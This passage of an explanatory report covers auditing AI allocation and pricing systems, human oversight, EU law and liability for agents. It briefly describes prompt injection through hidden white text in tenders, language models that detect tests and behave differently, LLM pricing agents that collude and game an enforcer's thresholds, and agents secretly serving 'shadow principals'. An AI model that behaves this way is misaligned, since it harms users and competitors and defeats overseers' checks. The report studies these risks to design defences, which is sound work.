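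A more modest goal is to show that a rule is close to a truthful one. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) studies how an auditor who can only submit bids and see results might do this when each participant's private information is a single number. Proving that a rule is exactly truthful takes too many trials. If two bidders can each bid any of 1,000 amounts, there are a million combinations, and the rule might violate truthfulness at only one. A rule that is far from truthful violates it at many combinations, so a sample is likely to reveal the problem. But a rule can be close to truthful in this sense and still be easy to exploit. Although the discount in the example affects only 0.5% of possible bids, a bidder who has found it can use it in every auction.

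This kind of audit also does not cover bidders who act together or one bidder using several names, unless the auditor searches for those too. It also does not show that the operator will run the same rule on the day of the sale.

### Trial runs in simulated markets

A simulated market lets all participants respond to one another, so it can reveal price wars, collusion and other problems that no single bidder causes. The designer or the platform usually runs the simulation. They need a model of the customers and copies of the participating agents, but competitors may not want to share their agents.

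Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents in higher-risk sectors may first have to prove themselves in a market sealed off from the real economy. As an example of the kind of harm that could spill over, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading is thought to have set off. Marwala goes further for African markets in a commentary for the United Nations University, arguing that no automated market mechanism should operate nationally or across the continent without a compulsory stress test and a named regulator with the power to withdraw it.

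Simulated results carry over only if the simulated participants resemble the real ones in the ways that affect the outcome. For example, the school-choice experiments show that a district using language models to compare the two versions of deferred acceptance would have picked the one under which people are less honest. The comparison might still have been accurate for families who used those models as agents.

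Most pricing simulations have all sellers set prices at the same time, which real sellers rarely do. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers update at different times, collusion depends strongly on what information their algorithms use to set prices. Testing software in a simulation with the wrong timing could therefore miss collusion that would occur in practice or predict collusion that would not.

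Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) write in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that pricing software may have so many possible inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them, and that a firm could hide the ones that lead to collusion. A test can therefore find collusion, but passing it doesn't prove that the software will never collude.

When the software is simple enough, an auditor can check what it would do in every situation instead of sampling its behavior. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) assumes that the auditor can freeze each firm's pricing policy and query it. The auditor then draws a graph with a point for each combination of last round's prices and an arrow from each point to the combination the policies would choose next.

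Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, and an arrow leads from each pair of prices to the pair they charge next. If they collude by threat, the arrow from high–high leads back to itself. If either seller cuts its price, the arrow leads to low–low, the price war that every deviation must pass through before returning to high–high. If the sellers compete, every arrow leads straight to low–low, and no pair lies on the way to another.

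Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure features of the graph, such as how often its paths pass through a single point and how many arrows lead into the final resting point. In tests on Q-learning sellers, these two measures correlated strongly with the usual profit-based measure of collusion. The auditor needs neither the firms' costs nor their training data. However, the paper is a preliminary draft, and the method suits programs that use only a short history. A language model that reads 100 rounds of history and its own notes can be in far too many different situations to map.

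A live trial avoids the problem of unrealistic participants, but it also has to last long enough for them to adapt. The month-long trial of the advertising network JTransNet was long enough to measure revenue but perhaps too short for advertisers to learn how to exploit the new rule.

### Calibrated regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose judging pricing software by its record in the real market. They treat a seller as competitive if its prices are close to the most profitable response to market conditions, including its rivals' prices. Sellers who collude pass up profitable price cuts, and a seller's own records can show whether it passed them up.

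Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, measures the profit that a seller passed up. Let pₜ be the price in round t, c the cost of one unit and xₜ(p) the share of customers who would have bought at price p. A replacement plan σ exchanges each price the seller used for some other price, such as 0.60 for every 0.66. Over T rounds:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

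A seller can have no learning regret and still have calibrated regret. In an example from the paper, customers value each of two products at anything from 0 to 1, and the second seller always charges 0.66. The first seller has a cost of 0.1 and can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Per 100 customers it earns about 17.8, slightly more than the 17.7 from the best single price, so it has no learning regret. If it had charged 0.60 instead of 0.66, it would have earned 19.1, so its calibrated regret is at least 1.3 per 100 customers.

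The test works as follows:

1. In every round, the seller's software records the probability it gave to each price, the price it then drew, and the resulting sales.
2. The auditor uses these records to estimate what the other prices would have sold.
3. For each price that the seller used, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement and adds up the gains.
4. The auditor repeats this for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest total.
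5. The auditor adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the result is at most twice a target level r.

The second step relies on randomness in the seller's own pricing. Suppose the software has a 10% chance of charging 5 in each of 100 rounds, charges it ten times, and makes six sales at that price. Each sale counts ten times to make up for the rounds with other prices, so the software would have made an estimated 60 sales if it had charged 5 in all 100 rounds. This works only if the seller charges each price some of the time. Software that doesn't can be changed to pick a price at random in a small share of rounds.

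The auditor needs no source code and no data from rivals. The guarantee requires at least

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, π is the smallest probability the seller gives to any price, and α is the acceptable chance of error. A seller whose true calibrated regret is at most r then passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability.

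With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, an error rate of 5% and random prices in 2% of rounds, the formula gives about 167 billion rounds. Software that set 1,000 prices a second would need more than five years to complete them. That many rounds is always enough, and estimates can be informative much sooner, but a petrol station could not set prices often enough to get the guarantee.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that sellers try every price. If a seller never charged some price, the auditor assumes the highest sales at that price that the records allow. A higher price never sells more, so a seller who sold to half of customers at 4 and never tried 5 is assumed to be able to sell to half at 5. The seller must show that its regret is low even on this assumption. If the software changes its prices slowly, the auditor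 can also estimate the probabilities from the prices charged.

The paper also shows that, even with the refinement, a seller that should fail the audit can pass if the auditor accepts too high a cost as plausible. In a simulation, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, when competitive prices would have been 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor thought 0.3 was plausible. The auditor therefore has to find out what costs are reasonable in that industry. Software suppliers could help by logging the cost each client enters.

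### Does passing prove that a market is competitive?

The case for the test is strongest when every seller is tested. If all sellers have almost no calibrated regret, their prices approach an equilibrium of the one-round pricing game, in which threats about the future play no part. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also favours this standard, partly because algorithms can easily meet it without cooperation from rivals.

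*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay well above the competitive level even when one seller never reacts to the other. Suppose two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to supply, and customers buy from the cheaper one and will pay up to 10. Seller B charges 4 or 9 with equal probability, whatever Seller A does. Seller A's software learns that undercutting 4 earns 3.99 every time, while charging 8.99 earns about 4.50 on average because it sells only when B charges 9, so it settles on 8.99. Customers then pay about 6.50 on average, although ordinary competition would bring the price close to zero.

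Seller A has no calibrated regret, so it passes the test. Seller B makes no threats and earns an average of 2, far more than it would in a price war. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that whenever one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, prices end up at a constant fraction of the monopoly level. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include cases without threats.

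Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that their test would catch seller B. Given A's price of 8.99, B could have charged 8.98 and won every customer, so its calibrated regret is high. They add that if two sellers keep prices above the competitive level, at least one of them must have calibrated regret. This answers the objection if the regulator tests every seller, but not if the law covers only sellers with learning software, because B needs only a coin to choose its prices. The example also weakens one of their arguments for making the test compulsory. They say that a firm has no reasonable business purpose in using software that fails to optimise, but B fails the test because its pricing is profitable.

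The test may be too strict in some markets. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that when the cheapest seller gets every customer, two learners of the common mean-based kind reach competitive prices without meeting the stricter standard. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market with less clear-cut competition in which one seller leads a mean-based learner to high prices while neither seller has any learning regret.

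A more radical objection is that one bidder's records may not contain the evidence of collusion. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each make bids spread evenly between 0 and 1. The higher bid averages 0.67 if they bid independently and 0.50 if they always bid the same amount, yet each bidder's own record looks the same either way. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove that no test of one bidder's bids can detect this, however much data it uses. They argue that calibrated regret can miss it too, because honest bids in a noisy market already show some regret, and a threshold lenient enough to pass honest bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. This claim depends on how noisy honest bidding is, and they have checked only part of it numerically.

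Bidders could end up in this position without any agreement by using the same model. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions under three different prompts each. After removing what the public information explained, the correlation between two bidders was 0.053 if they used the same model and almost exactly zero if they used different ones. This shows that the effect exists, but a correlation that small would cost a seller little, so it doesn't show a serious problem yet.

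Comparing bidders with one another would reveal strong coordination in a simulation, but the method is less reliable in real markets. In 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, the behavior of many pairs of bidders was correlated for ordinary reasons. To keep false alarms to 5%, an auditor would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81.

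### Rules for the whole market

Xu and colleagues recommend counting independent bidders instead of trying to detect conspiracies, since one firm that lawfully runs several bidding accounts looks the same as several firms that conspire. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, is the sum of the squared market shares. Ten names with 10% each give an index of 0.10, but if one firm runs five of them, the index is really 0.30. In the Ethereum data, grouping 40 bidding identities under their 23 operators raised the index by 247.5%. A platform or regulator that required bidders to register their owners could group accounts this way routinely. To detect the kind of link that Xu and colleagues measured, it would also have to record which model each bidder uses.

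Registration can also determine what an agent may do. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* proposes making access to bank accounts, legal contracts, online platforms and computing power conditional on verified properties of the agent. An agent that drafts orders for a person to send might get easier access than one that spots opportunities and launches other agents to pursue them. Donnat argues that legal recognition has to come first, because every other rule needs someone to apply to. The paper is a design proposal and includes no experiment.

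*Institutional AI* tests a set of market rules on two firms, each run by a language model. The firms chose how much of two products to make, and could collude by each specialising in one. Some agents had no rules, some had a written ban on collusion in their prompts, and some faced an automated enforcer.

The enforcer published its rules before the market opened. An ordinary program, not a language model, monitored the quantities for warning signs, such as one firm dominating a product. A firm that triggered the rules received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round. The last resort was suspension. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to normal behaviour. A permanent log recorded the evidence and the rule behind each penalty, so an outsider could check the enforcer's decisions.

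The researchers rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). Each arrangement had 90 runs across six pairings of three models.

| Arrangement | Average rating | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Automated enforcer | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The enforcer lowered the average rating in all six pairings. The ban reduced the rating from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini, the model that had responded to such instructions in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment. A ban can therefore have opposite effects on the same model in different markets.

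The agents kept triggering the enforcer's rules. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, so it didn't work by deterrence alone. It also checked for much the same signs that the researchers used to rate collusion. Agents could improve their rating by learning to avoid those signs without competing harder, and the paper acknowledges that firms might game the enforcer's fixed thresholds. The fall in profits isn't conclusive evidence of more competition, because the fines also reduced profits.

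*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tested another simulated regulator, which charged pricing agents a penalty based on the expected damage to customers. The penalties fell mostly in periods of sustained high prices and shrank as prices returned to the competitive level. In both experiments, the researchers could calculate the enforcer's competitive benchmark because they had written the rules of demand. A real regulator would have to estimate it, with the same uncertainty about costs that affects the calibrated-regret test.

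### After the audit

Each of these methods examines a system as it was at a particular time. The audit in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* holds the network's weights fixed. Hartline, Long and Zhang want sellers to pass their test continually, but each pass covers only the sales in that record. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between collusive and competitive software and the coin selects the competitive kind, the seller passes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that no test based only on such records could do better. *Institutional AI* attaches a digital fingerprint to its rulebook, which would reveal any change to the rules but not a change to the agents. A cryptographic commitment to a network's weights similarly covers the operator's software but not the participants'.

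Participants may also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. *Institutional AI* cites evidence that language models can sometimes infer that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Good behaviour is harder to stage in records of real sales, because the seller would have to behave well all the time.

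If the operator announces a trial, participants know they are being tested and may wait until it ends to exploit a flaw. Suppose a bidder finds the discount at 8.42 during a trial of 100 auctions, with 10,000 more to follow if the trial goes well. Using it during the trial would bring at most 300 and might lead the platform to fix the flaw, while waiting could bring 30,000. A trial with no sign of manipulation is therefore weak evidence that nobody has found a profitable lie.

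An auditor paid by the operator it audits can also have an incentive to conceal flaws. Suppose an operator pays 100 for each audit and will order ten more if the rule passes but none if it fails. An auditor who reports a flaw then loses 1,000 in fees. If outsiders discover a concealed flaw one time in five, the penalty must exceed 5,000 to make concealment unprofitable. A regulator could remove this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fund to which all operators contribute.

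An auditor who wants to please the operator can do so without lying. In the first example, testing only whole-number bids was enough to produce a clean report with accurate figures. Publishing the misreports the auditor tried would let others see how thorough the auditor had been, and rewarding anyone who found a better one would encourage them to keep looking.

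## Human review, appeal and legal responsibility

An audit examines how a rule treats thousands of cases, while a rejected applicant wants someone to look at one. Laws on automated decisions therefore rely heavily on human reviewers, and governments often point to them when they introduce an AI system, as Albania now does with Diella. The argument that a reviewer makes an AI-run allocation safe has four premises:

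1. The reviewer sees what matters to the decision.
2. The reviewer has time to examine it.
3. The reviewer can overrule the system, and does so when it is wrong.
4. The system's advice does not distort the reviewer's own judgement.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

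### What reviewers see, and how long they have

If a supplier hides an instruction in white text in its tender and a language model gives the tender 95 points, a reviewer who opens the file sees only an ordinary tender and a high score. The reviewer would be more likely to notice the problem if they read the tender before seeing the score. Collusion between bidders is even harder to detect from a single file.

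Reviewers also need a standard for judging decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a machine has unduly influenced a decision without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, the firm that built the system and the firm that uses it may understand fairness differently, and the reviewer may not know whose view to apply.

Human review assumes that reviewers have enough time for each case, which is easy to check with arithmetic. An office with 1,000 applications and 100 hours of staff time can spend an average of six minutes on each. Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) quotes Green from the *Financial Times* as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. The advertising auctions described earlier finish in milliseconds, so nobody can approve individual results. People can only choose the rule and its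 limits, and look at the records later.

### Overruling the system without making things worse

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of the errors but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which is 45, so total errors rise from 100 to 115. If the reviewer corrected 60 errors and still overturned 45 correct decisions, the total would fall to 85. The power to overrule is therefore useful only when the reviewer can tell good decisions from bad ones fairly well.

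*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on how AI advice affects professionals' choices between applicants. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained simple prediction models on the results. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking staff chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. Some chose alone, while others had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

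Participants followed the two systems equally often, but they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades differed by two points. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

Participants ignored much good advice, but their decisions still moved toward the systems' recommendations and absorbed some of the bias in them. People choosing alone favoured women, while those using the generic system favoured men and also discriminated against Italian applicants. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the preference by nationality, because participants overrode its advice to follow their own preferences. The stakes were a few euros and the models were simple, so the size of these effects may not carry over to real hiring, but a warning about discrimination was clearly not enough to prevent it.

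In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants discussed how they would act at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer advice on when to override a system. A formal right to overrule means little to staff who think their employer would rather they didn't use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that overriding a system should not hurt their careers, as it could if managers measure them by how many cases they finish, and that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong.

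The same work describes other evidence that advice distorts judgement. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's risk score for a defendant did not make more accurate decisions, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew. Dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. The influence of advice can also fade. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old practice.

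Better advice can make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a study in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced colleagues when both used a higher-quality one. The usual explanation is that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

Explanations and practice may not teach reviewers to reject poor recommendations. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard such recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. It also cites successes, such as British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's errors. Those experts could check the advice against their own knowledge, which a reviewer who knows only what the system displays cannot do.

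A reviewer can also undermine a mechanism that works. In the second-price auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, suppose a reviewer thinks 7 is too low a price for someone who bid 10 and raises it to 8.5, halfway between the top two bids. Once bidders expect this, the top bidder does better by bidding 7.01 than 10, and the auction is no longer strategyproof. Incentives depend on the rule and the reviewer together. A reviewer who may only cancel a result for reasons fixed in advance, such as a forged identity, distorts incentives less than one who may adjust it.

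### Approval, appeal and sampling

A reviewer who must approve every decision has little time for each one. Reviewing only appeals leaves more time for cases that someone thinks are wrong, but people often can't tell when a decision is wrong. If a system wrongly rejects 100 applicants, 20 of them appeal and the reviewer corrects half of those decisions, 90 errors remain. People who wrongly win a place or contract don't appeal. Where the number of places is fixed, a successful appeal also takes a place from someone else unless the operator has kept some in reserve.

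A third approach is to judge a random sample carefully. With the same 100 hours, the office could spend two hours on each of 50 applications. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed using such judgements to steer AI systems in his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. Under his proposal, many competing systems score every case, a human jury judges a few, and the systems that come closest to the jury gain the most influence or reward. In September 2025 he contrasted this with letting a single AI allocate funding, and said he expected applicants to attack such an AI with hidden instructions wherever they could.

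Suppose two systems score two sampled grant applications out of 10. System A gives them 8 and 2, system B gives them 4 and 6, and the jury gives them 7 and 3. A weighted average with three-quarters on A and one-quarter on B matches the jury exactly:

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 4 = 7 and ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3.

The operator then applies these weights to all the other applications. If A scores an application 9 and B scores it 5, the result is 8. A developer whose system follows hidden instructions loses influence whenever the jury samples an affected application, so developers have a reason to fix the weakness.

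A real operator would need far more than two samples to set reliable weights. The jury should also judge without seeing the systems' scores, which may sway it. Even then, a system succeeds by predicting the jury, so it will learn the jury's prejudices along with its good sense. The operator must draw the sample unpredictably, after the systems have submitted their scores.

Sampling can deter applicants too. Let G be the gain from cheating, s the share of cases that the jury examines, d the chance that it recognises cheating when it looks, and F the fine. A supplier who is caught loses the gain and pays the fine, so cheating brings (1 − sd)G − sdF on average. It stops being worthwhile when

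F > G × (1 − sd) / (sd).

The table shows the fine needed when cheating on a tender is worth €10,000.

| Share examined | Jury always recognises cheating | Jury recognises it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €990,000 | €1,990,000 |
| 5% | €190,000 | €390,000 |
| 20% | €40,000 | €90,000 |
| 50% | €10,000 | €30,000 |

A small firm may be unable to pay €390,000, in which case the fine does not deter it and the operator has to examine more tenders. Large fines also hurt honest suppliers when juries make mistakes. If the jury examines 5% of tenders and wrongly finds cheating in 1% of the honest ones it sees, a fine of €390,000 costs an honest supplier €195 per tender on average.

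Sampling works much better against repeated cheating than against a single instance. If an operator rigs all 1,000 of its decisions and a jury examines 1% of them, recognising half of the rigged ones it sees, the jury catches at least one about 99.9% of the time. A supplier who cheats once under the same arrangement escapes 99.5% of the time. Sampling also doesn't help an applicant whose case the jury didn't draw, so it can't replace a right of appeal.

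### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

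Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which could have made it easy to avoid by having an official sign whatever a computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in the 2023 SCHUFA case (C-634/21), ruling that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an AI's ranking of job applicants might fall under the article if the employer relies on it, even if a person signs the final decision.

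An earlier ruling on airline passenger data (C-817/19) required people to review automated matches individually and barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement. *Better Together* cites both cases as the source of the legal link between fairness and human intervention, and argues that the link needs further thought. The experiments on reviewers support a stronger criticism.

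In a third ruling, from a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract (C-203/22), the Court held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. An operator might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation helps someone to appeal, but future applicants can also use it to learn which features to change, a problem studied in research on strategic classification.

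Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals, not companies, so a construction firm that loses a public tender cannot invoke it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make clear that a firm may rely on an automated decision for a contract even where a person could have made the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output or disregard it, and stop the system. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the oversight duty covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

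These duties address several assumptions behind the argument for human reviewers, but neither article sets a minimum time per case. An overseer who is aware of over-reliance may still be unable to resist it. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine therefore want the Act to require tests of whether human oversight works.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The list includes systems that assign pupils to schools, select job applicants, assess people's credit or decide on public benefits, but not public procurement or advertising auctions. An ordinary program that runs deferred acceptance would probably fall outside the Act, because it only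 executes rules that people wrote.

Green proposes to move the burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it. One practical advantage is that researchers can test reviewers in advance, much as auditors test a rule. The process would be slow, and public approval can't correct individual mistakes, so people would still need a right of appeal.

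### When pricing agents collude

Competition law punishes agreements, not high prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and Article 101 of the EU treaty requires an agreement, a decision by an association of firms or a "concerted practice". Two sellers break neither law if each independently stops cutting prices after noticing that cuts provoke price wars. The language-model sellers in the earlier experiments often did this.

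The boundary is harder to draw when competitors use software from the same supplier. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and leases, which it used to recommend prices to all of them. In a settlement the department announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competitors' private data when its software sets prices, and to train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that discouraged price cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor, but paid no fine. Greystar, the largest American landlord, had agreed to settle in August 2025.

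Competitors can sometimes use the same pricing software without breaking the law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same program. The hotels had not pooled confidential data through it and were free to ignore its recommendations.

Two states have since written rules for such programs. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers rented homes. It treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that combines data from several owners and recommends prices. RealPage challenged the law in court on free-speech grounds. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies in all industries to any pricing method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, private or public. It prohibits firms from using such a method as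 part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others to adopt the method's prices. It also lets a lawsuit proceed with less initial evidence that the firms did not act independently.

| Situation | General competition law | New state rules |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers agree to have their agents keep prices high | Illegal | Illegal |
| Landlords send private data to one supplier and follow its prices | Illegal if there is proof of an agreement | New York treats this as an agreement; California requires an agreement or coercion |
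| Two shops run separate agents that see public prices and stop undercutting each other | Legal without an agreement | Not covered |

Most of the collusion experiments describe the case in the last row. Banning high prices outright would be a poor solution, because prices also rise when costs or demand do. Under Hartline and colleagues' calibrated-regret test, a firm would have to show from its own records that it competed reasonably, rather than that it made no agreement, but no legislature has adopted the test.

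If two AI agents write to each other and settle on a price, the messages look like an agreement, although no person made it or knew of it. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2017 that companies could not escape responsibility by hiding behind a computer program. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that travel agents could be presumed to have colluded if they knew of a message in their shared booking system announcing a cap on discounts and did not distance themselves from it. A firm that reads its agents' logs may therefore be easier to hold liable than one that doesn't, unless the law also penalises failing to read them.

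### Loyalty to the user

An agent can also act against its own user. The law of agency has dealt with this problem for centuries, in relationships such as those between clients and lawyers or owners and brokers. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses this law as a guide to AI agents without claiming that it applies to them directly. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an agent must tell the principal, the person it acts for, any facts the principal would want to know. It must also be loyal, which means it must not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else.

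Suppose a user tells a shopping agent that an item is worth 10 to them, the seller's cost is 4, and the two sides would normally settle at 7. If the same company supplies the seller's agent and lets it see that the user would pay up to 10, the price may rise to 9.90, and the user loses 2.90. A human broker who passed on the user's limit would have breached the duty of loyalty. Software cannot breach that duty, because the Restatement recognises only people and organisations with legal capacity as agents. The user would have to pursue the supplier, and would first have to find out what happened.

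Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may secretly serve. They expect some advertising budgets to move from websites to developing agents once people stop looking at websites. Users with money and skill can build or adapt their own agents, while others have to accept a standard one.

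An agent with no conflict of interest can still fail its user, because nobody can state all their preferences. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that the agent may also misread the preferences people do state. Delegating the purchase of a house is riskier than delegating the sale, because a seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer also cares about schools, commuting, noise and much else. A good agent has to know when to stop and ask, but asking too often removes the benefit of having an agent. Agency law similarly requires agents to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes seek clarification.

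Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling agents work less well on AI:

- **Incentives.** Commission and profit shares motivate people because they want money. An AI system pursues whatever goal its training and instructions give it. Making it care about its own wealth would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent, and many failures come from incompetence, which incentives don't cure.
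- **Monitoring.** Agents can act too fast and too often for people to follow. Using a second AI as the monitor brings in another system with similar weaknesses.
- **Enforcement.** Fines, prison and disgrace mean nothing to software, and switching off an agent that runs an important business may be very costly.

There are good replies to parts of Kolt's objection. An agent told to maximise profit has some reason to avoid fines, and the automated enforcer in *Institutional AI* did reduce signs of collusion, although its agents kept breaking the rules. Legal penalties can also fall on developers and users, who do care about money. Kolt accepts this and makes liability one of three principles for governing agents. He also accepts that AI agents are in some ways easier to monitor than people, because they can log every action and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible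 on humans. An investigator can give a copy of the agent the same offers with one detail changed and see whether it favours its maker's products. Kolt's objection remains strong for harm that nobody measures, such as the slightly worse deals that people with weaker agents accepted in Project Deal without noticing.

Some proposals would create a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to justify how its actions served the user. This would help most where the agent's supplier also sells to the other side. But a language model can produce a convincing justification for almost any purchase, so a court would need the agent's logs and the alternatives it rejected.

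### When no person is named

An AI's decision depends on the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent, the one that deployed it, and the user who gave the instructions. Each can blame the others or the AI. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about refunds, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

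Applying agency law too literally could let firms reduce their liability by supervising their agents less, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt instead proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, an average loss of 10. The developer could remove the risk by spending 2, the company using the agent by spending 5, and the customer by spending 20. If the customer bears the loss, they will do nothing, because prevention costs more than it saves. If the developer bears it, they will spend 2 to remove the risk. In practice, a court has to work out these costs after the event, and the developer may know far more about them than anyone else.

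Agency law also makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and this liability could extend to companies that deploy AI carelessly. But it covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Courts could hold specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, as they do with human experts. Careful developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to weaker firms.

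New EU rules on defective products treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Compensation covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a firm that loses a contract because an AI misjudged its tender cannot claim under these rules. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Albania's Constitutional Court has said that responsibility for public decisions stays with the official who holds the power by law, which guarantees that there is someone to sue or dismiss. Green warns, however, that human oversight can shift blame for a faulty system from the agency and the vendor onto front-line staff. It makes little sense to hold an official responsible who has six minutes per case, sees only a score and would suffer for overruling it. The people who chose the system, set the workload and can switch it off had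 more power to prevent the error, but they escape responsibility under a law that names only the person who signs.
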